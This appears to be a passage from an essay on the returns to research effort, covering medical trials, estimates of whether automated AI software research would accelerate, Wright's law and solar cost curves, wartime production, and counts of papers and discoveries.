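PubMed's labels may exaggerate the growth in trials. In *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) trained a language model to identify papers reporting the results of trials of medicines, with error rates below 5%. They found about 150,000 such papers from 2010 to 2022, and the number per year was essentially constant. Bloom and colleagues' method shows an increase over the same years because it also counts reviews and other papers that only discuss trials. The number of papers citing trials nearly doubled, largely because of growth in China, while their average quality fell. Most of these papers are not trials themselves.

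Durvasula and colleagues find no support for a decline in medical research productivity since 2010. Most of the mortality data are from before 2010, so the table could still be right. If the same error affected earlier decades, trials grew more slowly than the table shows. This would raise the estimate for all cancers above 0.4 but leave the estimate for heart disease at zero.

A period with a constant number of trials per year would be a good test of the logarithmic model, which predicts steady progress only when effort is growing. If the number of trials per year had grown by 8% a year until 2010 and then stopped growing, cumulative effort would have doubled between 2010 and about 2022. Annual gains in health should then have halved under logarithmic returns but stayed the same under constant returns. American life expectancy did stall in the 2010s and then fell, but drug overdoses and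 COVID-19 contributed heavily to that, so the test would need death rates for individual diseases. It would also need a better measure of effort than the number of trials, since a trial today can cost many times as much per patient as one in the 1980s.

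## Returns to research on AI software

Research on AI software is growing far faster than research on heart disease, where publications took more than forty years to rise fivefold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which would give a fivefold rise in under two years.

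Economists usually measure progress in AI software by software efficiency, meaning how little computing power ("compute") a program needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. They then use the growth equation for TFP to estimate r = λ/β, the duplication parameter divided by the diminishing-returns parameter.

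As with TFP, this ratio is the returns exponent γ, here for the level of efficiency. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

### Why it matters whether r is above one

Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software. Doubling their efficiency would let the same computers run twice as many of them. If r is above one, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the workforce available for the next, so progress speeds up. If r is below one, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty, and progress slows.

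Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, if nothing else slows it.

A λ of 1.4 is surprisingly high, since duplicated work should keep λ below one. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the separate values of λ and β.

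Taken literally, the equation makes efficiency infinite at a finite date whenever r is above one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this result depends on the power law. If efficiency A instead grows at a rate of A log A, progress still accelerates forever, but A is finite at every date. Ord also points out that reaching infinity would require the time for each round of AI improving AI to shrink toward zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more.

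### From naive ratios to Bayesian fits

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways to estimate r. The naive method divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of current effort, as the chip estimates above do. Linear regression uses the changes from one period to the next, but it fails if efficiency ever falls or stands still. Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the growth equation and finds the λ and β that make the observed history most probable. A Bayesian fit adds a prior for each parameter, so it can give an answer even when data are scarce.

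Erdil and colleagues first applied maximum likelihood to American TFP and estimated r at about 0.25, close to the earlier estimates of around 0.3. But TFP and research effort rose so nearly in step that the 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that research effort had no effect on TFP, so anyone who uses the estimate needs other grounds for believing that research raises productivity.

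Their best software data covers Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into efficiency gains, counting about 99 points as one doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on the project's testing platform. They estimated r at 0.83, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12.

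The naive method gives 2.4 for the same data, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. A likely reason for the gap, as with chips, is that the project was young, so cumulative effort grew faster than current effort. If a project starts with no past effort and its current effort grows at 23% a year, its cumulative effort is still growing at 34% a year after five years.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. The fitted model allows for such jumps only because its data include this one. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model only to earlier years, the probability it gave to such a jump was almost zero.

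Chess also shows how much the unit of measurement matters. With an r of 0.83, returns are close to constant when progress is measured in efficiency. At that r, each doubling of cumulative effort adds about 82 Elo points, whatever the engine's current rating, so returns are logarithmic when progress is measured in playing strength.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, so they used Bayesian fits. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. In linear programming, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources, a doubling took more than six years. The intervals were very wide. For computer vision, they ran from 0.22 to 4.05 for β and from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ.

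These fits also assume that λ and β are positive, so r cannot be zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence against logarithmic returns.

### Estimates for today's AI

Tadepalli calculates r from the growth rates of efficiency and research staff, which are 0.92 and 0.86 a year in natural logarithms. Efficiency therefore multiplies by e^0.92, or 2.5, each year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 (2^1.07) times as efficient.

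The growth rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the first row of the table and a sixth on each of the others. The last column gives the r that each estimate would imply alone.

| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a language model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
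| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, r was above one in 56% of the simulations, and its 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate an r of one. They assume that training efficiency and research effort both triple every year, where research effort includes staff and compute for experiments. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year when improvements made after the initial training are included. Using that estimate would raise r to 2.1.

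Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who, like Erdil and colleagues, counted authors of papers. The next table compares the results, with 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the others.

| Estimate | Software | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and compute | 1 | none |
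| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Authors | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Authors | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The central estimates are all much closer to constant returns than to a logarithm. But most of the intervals include 1, so they leave open whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

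While people still do part of the research, an r above one is not enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Gains in AI capability must also raise research productivity by enough. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from using AI, or about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate.

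### Compute grew alongside researchers

All these estimates come from years when compute was also growing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to more compute.

Some software improvements are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a lot of compute in a large training run but little in a small one. In a study Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and others accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The 0.10 in the first table comes from this factor of 2.6. If researchers could have achieved only that 2.6-fold gain without more compute, returns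 would have been nearly logarithmic.

That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large scales because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they might have found other improvements.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software and additional compute each account for half of recent AI progress. Two estimates of the software share in Tadepalli's paper are 46% and 52%. But both estimates treat the contributions of software and compute as separate, and an improvement that works only on a large computer can't be attributed to either one alone.

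Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input, total input has grown at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

The fall is much larger if compute stops growing. Doubling the researchers would then raise total input by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26, and r for researchers alone would be 0.27. If additional researchers could not make up for a shortage of experiments at all, r would be zero. The evidence on whether they can is contradictory. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that researchers could readily replace compute when the estimate counted all research compute, but not at all when it counted experiments at the scale of the largest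 models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports the second result and reports that the improvements with the largest benefits at scale take the most compute to find and check.

### Research outside the companies

AI companies also use ideas from universities and neighbouring fields, but their own staff numbers don't include the people who produced those ideas. These numbers also grow unusually fast because the companies were recently small. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. With that measure of effort, r would be 4.4 instead of 1.07. The same problem arose in chip research, where γ was about twice as high for the whole industry as for Intel alone.

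Counting authors has the same problem, because someone has to decide which papers belong to the field. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out relevant research biases r only if that research grew at a different rate from the rest. Nobody has good data on whether it did.

### Training, running and capability

Most estimates of r use the efficiency of training a model. The efficiency of running a model is more relevant to automated research, because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of computers can run. But Tadepalli's data on running costs cover only a few openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025.

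Neither measure includes the ability to do something new. Tadepalli therefore estimates a separate return for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. This estimate is based on the growing length of the tasks that models complete. The tasks left for people limit total research output, however much AI labour is available. In the central estimate, each doubling of research effort raises this limit about 11-fold (an exponent of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22).

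On the Epoch capability index, each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is one, each doubling of research effort also adds about 4.5 points, so returns are logarithmic. The same research could thus have a γ of 3.45, about one, or zero, depending on the measure of progress.

### The case for experiments

Better statistics cannot fully solve these problems, because companies tend to hire researchers and buy compute at the same time. They may also do more of both when a line of research looks promising, so progress can lead to more effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one.

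Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A few months of such an experiment could reveal a lot about λ and the need for compute, but much less about β, whose effect appears only as progress accumulates. Estimating β would take a longer study, or teams that start from software of different ages. But researchers given five-year-old software would already know many of the improvements that came next.

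Companies could help sooner by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

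### What a fast-growing field can show

American research effort took about seventy years to rise 23-fold. At their recent growth rate, the leading AI companies would increase their staff by the same factor in less than four years. A short record of AI research can therefore cover a wide range of effort, and wars, regulation or changes in official statistics have less time to distort it. Effort on Stockfish also tracked its efficiency less closely than research effort tracked TFP, which is why Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately.

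Rapid progress also makes the curves easier to tell apart. American corn yields rose by about a third in 25 years, too little to distinguish a straight line from an exponential. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. If efficiency grew with the logarithm of effort and the first doubling of effort had doubled efficiency, a 700-fold gain would have taken 699 doublings. Even if the first doubling had raised efficiency tenfold, the gain would have taken 78. Effort could not plausibly have doubled that many times in seven years, even after correcting for missing research or compute, so the level of efficiency has not followed a logarithm.

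Early returns may not last, though. AI researchers have already made some of the easier gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits. In cancer research, γ was above one for about a decade before research productivity fell steeply. Dividing Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of λ by that of β gives about 1.0 for linear programming, a much older field than deep learning, and 1.4 for computer vision. That would fit returns declining gradually as a field ages, but the intervals for the two fields overlap almost completely.

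## Cost declines with cumulative production

The classic experience curve, one of Cotton-Barratt's examples of logarithmic returns, comes from Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 Wright reported that the labour cost of an airframe fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general formula, now often called Wright's law, is

cost = c × Q^(−b)

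where Q is cumulative production and c is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of Q cuts the cost by the share 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% means that b is 0.32.

According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an American military thesis from the 1960s, Wright's claim was about the average labour cost of all the airframes built so far, not the cost of the latest one. Both costs follow the same exponent once production is large. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright avoided the term "learning curve" and proposed three explanations for the pattern.

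If cumulative production Q stands in for research effort, units per dollar grow as Q^b, so the returns exponent γ is b. As with any power law, returns are logarithmic only in the sense that each doubling of Q raises units per dollar by the same percentage. If progress means dollars saved per unit, γ is negative (−b), because the cost cannot fall below zero.

### Solar panels

The solar industry's annual technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), gives a learning rate of 26% for solar panels from 1976 to 2025, so b is 0.43. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts of panels, and the price was $0.09 per watt. The next doubling, to 6,356 gigawatts, should therefore lower the price to about $0.067. At the 2025 rate of 706 gigawatts a year, that doubling would take four and a half years, and the one after it would take nine.

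Cumulative shipments have doubled ten times since the end of 2003, when they were 3.1 gigawatts. Along the fitted curve, ten doublings raise watts per dollar 20-fold. If watts per dollar had instead grown logarithmically, with the same 35% gain from the first doubling, they would have risen only 4.5-fold.

The learning rate depends on the data used. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* uses installed capacity instead of shipments, and its lower rate would give a 9-fold gain over ten doublings.

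Prices can also depart from the curve for years. Cumulative shipments grew by 29% in 2025, which should have lowered the price by 10%. Instead, the price rose by about 9%, although manufacturers had not become worse at making panels. ITRPV links the rise to new Chinese market regulation, after overcapacity had helped push prices down sharply in 2024.

### Which formula forecasts best?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting technology costs, using data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For every possible date, they fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

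| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, but slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse over long periods |
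| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Fitted past data well but forecast badly |

"Moore" here means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which generalises Moore's law for chips. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. All six formulas are power laws, exponentials or combinations of the two, so the comparison did not test whether units per dollar grow logarithmically.

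The forecasts were also imprecise. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Later work asked how large such errors should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward trend. In the simplest version, someone who estimates the trend from m years of changes and forecasts τ years ahead makes an error with variance

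σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, the terms are 10 and 20, so a wrong trend accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's law, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production.

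The median b in Lafond and colleagues' data is about 0.6, a learning rate of 34%. The values run from 0.07 for wind turbines to more than 2.5 for milk and cars, although the very high ones depend heavily on a correction for production before the records begin. The median is probably too high for technology in general, because the data came mostly from published experience curves and the researchers started from technologies that had improved significantly. Products whose costs stayed level were therefore unlikely to be included.

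### Why time predicts cost almost as well as production

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. Suppose cost falls exponentially at a rate μ, and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r. Then Q = e^(rt), so t = ln Q / r, and

cost = c × e^(−μt) = c × Q^(−μ/r)

If cost falls exponentially at rate μ while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, cost follows Wright's law with b = μ/r, even if production has no effect on cost. In Lafond and colleagues' data, solar costs fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as their direct estimate of b.

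Fluctuations in production could help tell the laws apart, but adding up production over many years smooths out those fluctuations. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of annual production.

Many estimates of γ for TFP, chips and AI software have the same problem. They divide the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of effort, which is Sahal's calculation with research in place of production. The estimates would be the same even if progress depended only on time.

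Solar power may soon provide a test, because shipments barely grew in 2025. If they stay at 706 gigawatts a year until 2035, Wright's law with b = 0.43 predicts a price of about $0.054 per watt. Moore's law predicts about $0.025 if the price keeps falling by 12% a year, the average rate since 1990 (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). But if solar prices remain as volatile as they have been, a ten-year forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7, so even a decade of level shipments might not show which law predicts prices better.

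### American production in the Second World War

An experience curve can also reflect the effect of cost on production. The economist William Nordhaus showed how misleading this can be. Suppose experience has no effect on a product's cost, but general technical progress lowers it by 5% a year. Demand grows by 5% a year for reasons other than price, and each 1% fall in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows by about 10% a year, so b appears to be 0.5. This implies a learning rate of 29%, when the true rate is zero.

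Wartime production largely avoids this problem, because armies order what the fighting requires. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studied the United States, which made military equipment for its own forces and its allies. Orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so time and cumulative production were less closely correlated than usual.

Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Annual or monthly output therefore cannot have been the main reason labour per car fell. The reason could still have been the passage of time, so Lafond and colleagues pooled many products and estimated the effects of experience and time together.

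| Data | b, ignoring time | b, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Unit costs, more than 500 products | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 categories | 0.19 | 0.11 | 46% |

Experience accounts for roughly half of the decline. The rest is a steady trend common to all the products, which could include knowledge from other industries. The evidence is weakest for contract prices, where the effect of experience is not statistically significant and disappears if each category has its own trend. Some alternative assumptions about production before the war gave the trend a larger share, but no plausible ones raised it above about 70%.

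"Experience" in this study covers everything that grew with a product's output, such as new machinery and research on that product. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study of Liberty ships, which were wartime cargo ships, in which most of the gain in labour productivity came from extra capital.

The wartime exponents are much lower than the median of 0.6 in the peacetime data. With b = 0.06, a hundredfold rise in cumulative production increases units per dollar by only about 30%, and the power law is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm. With b = 0.22, the increase is 2.8-fold, and the power law is clearly different from a logarithm.

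### Curves that flatten or reverse

The newest large test, by Baumgärtner and Farmer, separates costs into components, using about 20,000 figures on solar and wind power from more than 60 countries. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm, such as installation and permits, have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. A likely reason is that turbines became cheaper partly by becoming bigger, which made them harder to install.

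If these trends continue, wind power will approach a minimum cost of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power will reach about $8 by 2050. The solar forecast uses Moore's law. With Wright's law and plausible assumptions about slower growth in construction, the forecast is $12 to $15. Solar power cost $44 in 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*.

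A fixed cost component bends the curve. Suppose half of a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production and the other half never changes. The first doubling lowers the total cost by 10%, but the sixth lowers it by only 5%. Units per dollar approach a ceiling, so γ eventually becomes negative, although a forecaster who saw only the early doublings would have estimated a positive b.

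Nuclear power has done worse. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, describe rising construction costs as a threat to its growth worldwide and look to China for ways to control them. Even in China, the savings came mostly from the first several units of a design, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, so building more reactors of the same design does not necessarily make them much cheaper.

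The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, in which expert judgement, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

For new technologies, forecasters may not know which curve to fit. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), on making hydrogen by splitting water, points out that some components may become cheaper with experience anywhere in the world, and others only with local experience. A single learning rate for the whole system does not distinguish between the two.

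### Random search for cheaper designs

Why should cost follow a power law at all? John Muth proposed a simple answer in 1986. Engineers repeatedly try random designs and keep the cheapest one found so far. If the cost of each new design is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected cost after t attempts is

1 / (1 + t)

After 9 attempts the expected cost is one-tenth, and after 99 it is one-hundredth. On average, a successful attempt halves both the cost and the chance that the next attempt will succeed. Each success therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so b is 1.

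Most products improve more slowly than this. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain the difference by dividing a product into components that affect one another. Changing one component gives new random costs to d components, including itself, and engineers keep the change only if the total cost of those d components falls. To halve the total, they need several low costs at once. The chance of a successful change is roughly proportional to the current cost raised to the power k × d, where k measures how rare very cheap versions of a single component are. This gives

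b = 1/(k × d)

If costs are spread evenly down to zero, k is 1. With k = 1 and d = 3, halving the cost makes the next success eight times as rare. The learning rate is then about 20%, as Wright found for airframes.

Muth's model is closely related to Kortum's model of the search for the best idea. If the costs of possible designs are spread evenly down to zero, units per dollar have a Pareto tail, so the highest value found grows as a power of the number of attempts. If no design can cost less than some minimum, only the part of the cost above that minimum follows the power law.

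The version with components can produce nearly logarithmic returns. If every change affects 30 components, b is about 0.03 and each doubling of attempts cuts cost by only 2%. But engineers don't search at random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. They consider products in which the connections between parts stay fixed, while much progress comes from redesigning those connections.

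### From production to research

The search model relates cost to attempts at improvement. Cumulative production is only one possible proxy for those attempts, and McNerney and colleagues also suggest cumulative investment, research spending and time. Different proxies can give very different values of γ. Solar costs fell at a rate of 0.121 a year in the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues. If research effort grew as fast as cumulative production, at 0.318 a year, γ for watts per dollar is 0.38. If research effort grew at only 0.1 a year, γ is 1.2, which means returns to research were increasing, although the experience curve is the same in both cases.

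Some evidence connects research with production. The wartime paper by Lafond and colleagues cites a study of a chemicals company in which cost followed production most closely for products with their own research projects. Companies have more reason to look for savings on a product they expect to make in large quantities, so production could be a fair proxy for research in such cases. But the paper also cites work showing that technologies improved substantially before anyone sold them, when cumulative production was close to zero.

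Larger factories and cheaper materials can also lower costs without any new research. Conversely, Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. On an experience curve, that increase appears as negative progress, even if researchers were improving the panels throughout.

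## Counts of papers, concepts and major discoveries

Papers are a more direct record of research than production figures, and the record goes back to the seventeenth century. Derek de Solla Price, the historian who founded the statistical study of science, estimated in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) that the numbers of papers and scientists had both doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, an increase of almost a millionfold. He explained the growth rate with citations. An average paper received about one citation a year, and a new paper required about 12. Every 12 existing papers therefore led to one new paper a year, a growth rate of about 8% that doesn't depend on whether the papers reported discoveries.

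Price expected growth in the richest countries to stall within 30 to 45 years of 1950. Sobkowicz (2026) points out in *Below the Surface* that saturation has not arrived and that researchers now publish about 3.5 million journal articles a year in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine.

Hardly anyone believes that every paper is an equal step forward, so the studies below try to count something rarer than papers, and their estimates of γ depend mostly on how rare it is. If papers were equal steps, γ would be about one, because the numbers of papers and scientists have grown at similar rates.

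### Rescher's law

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate results, F, grows with the logarithm of total output, Q:

F ∝ log Q

If total output grows exponentially, first-rate results then arrive at a constant rate. Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, derives a version of this law from a definition. The significance of new information is the proportion by which it enlarges the existing stock, ΔI/I, and only information above some threshold of significance counts as knowledge. Adding up these proportions gives

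K = ∫ dI/I = log I

This derivation assumes most of its conclusion, because Rescher's definition of significance produces a logarithm for any field, whatever its researchers find. By that definition, the theory of relativity would have been a tenth as significant if physicists had already published ten times as many papers by 1905.

Rescher's illustrations do not all fit a logarithm either. One compares research to pumping air out of a container, where the first 90% comes out easily, the next 9% takes as much work again, and so does the next 0.9%. The amount of air removed approaches a ceiling, as in a saturating exponential. Rescher also writes that doubling knowledge takes four times as much information, which is a square-root law (γ = 0.5). Under a logarithm, a field with 1,000 papers would need a million to double its knowledge.

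"Rousseau's law" holds that the number of important works is the square root of the total. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, quotes Rescher attributing it to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and asks whether Rousseau ever stated it. Price had a related rule that, among N authors, √N write about half of the papers. In a country with a million scientists, about 1,000 would produce half of the papers and, Price guessed, 70–80% of the important content.

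Both rules can describe the same field if they refer to different levels of quality. *Quality Retardation* (Rescher, 2006) argues that work that meets a higher standard accumulates more slowly. One model gives each level its own exponent. The table shows what happens when a field's total output rises from 1,000 papers to a million.

| Quality level | At 1,000 papers | At 1 million papers | Increase |
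|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold |
| Q^0.75 | 178 | 31,623 | 178-fold |
| Q^0.5 (square-root rule) | 32 | 1,000 | 32-fold |
| ln Q (Rescher's first-rate results) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2-fold |

If total output grows as fast as research effort, these exponents are estimates of γ. An analyst can then get a low estimate by setting a high standard for which results to count.

In Rescher's own data on physics, γ depends heavily on the level counted. The American register of scientists divided physics into 12 areas and 90 specialties in 1954, and into 16 areas and 210 specialties by 1970. The number of American scientists was growing by about 6% a year, so γ was about 0.3 for areas and 0.9 for specialties.

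Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the number of people working in each field, except in the early phases of both fields, when a square root fitted better. γ would then have started near 0.5 and fallen towards zero as the fields matured. The ratio between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors also fluctuated a lot, so the logarithm describes a long-run tendency at best.

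This is the most direct test of Rescher's law, but it counts people whom later generations remember. If histories of mathematics don't get longer as the field grows, the number of famous names will grow slowly even if the amount of excellent work grows quickly. Wagner-Döbler also looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, and found constant or increasing returns.

### Concepts in titles and abstracts

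*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) measured the range of topics scientists write about. The method splits article titles into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and ignores general words such as "study" and "effect". It counts how many different phrases appear in a batch of 10,000 phrases, drawn from about 3,000 articles. The batches have to be the same size because a larger literature would contain more different phrases even if it covered no more topics.

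Milojević applied this method to about 440,000 physics articles, 160,000 astronomy articles and 19.6 million biomedical articles, over periods of 67 to 125 years. The number of papers published each year rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while the number of different phrases per batch rose by a factor of a few. If that factor was three, γ was between 0.16 and 0.24. Milojević describes the growth in phrases as linear, which would make γ zero during periods when the number of papers grew exponentially.

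The range of topics did not follow the number of papers closely. Physicists published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, but their range of topics did not shrink. The range grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was flat.

However, a batch measures variety at one time, while progress accumulates. If physicists dropped all their topics every decade and took up the same number of new ones, the count per batch would stay level while the total number of concepts ever studied kept rising. The count also cannot exceed 10,000, so it could not have grown a thousandfold as the number of papers did. Milojević's results are good evidence that the number of papers exaggerates the growth of science, but they do not show that knowledge grows logarithmically.

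*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tracks when ideas appear and disappear in computer science. It counts every noun in the abstracts of 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 as an idea. An idea becomes active when at least 10 papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and disappears after three years below that threshold.

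The number of active ideas rose along an S-shaped curve after each of two breakthroughs, the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The count has begun to bend downwards again since large language models took off in 2022, although Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure. During the declines, the number of active ideas fell as the number of papers grew, so γ was negative.

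Each breakthrough came about five years after the one before, so each curve is fitted to only five or six annual points. A curve with a ceiling, a growth rate, a midpoint and a rate of decline can fit that few points almost wherever they fall. A noun can also disappear because researchers solved the problem it refers to or found a better method. AI training became far more efficient over the same period, so researchers were making rapid progress while this measure showed their field running out of ideas. The study is better evidence of how widely researchers spread their attention than of what their work achieved.

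### Species, elements and asteroids

Some discoveries are easy to count because each one is a distinct object. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) examines mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets, which are mostly asteroids. Zoologists have described about 250 new mammal species per decade since 1760, and scientists have found about four new elements per decade since the late seventeenth century. Both totals have grown roughly linearly. If the effort behind them grew exponentially, γ is zero. The number of known minor planets has grown almost exponentially, which implies a γ above zero.

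Arbesman also estimated how quickly discovery became harder, using size as a proxy for ease of discovery. Larger mammals and asteroids are easier to find, while heavier elements are harder to find because they are rarer and less stable. In all three cases, ease of discovery declined roughly exponentially.

| Discovery | Measure of ease | Decline per year | Time for ease to halve | Share of variation explained (R²) |
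|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | Mean diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammals | Mean body mass | 2.6% | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Elements | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.75% | 93 years | 0.35 |

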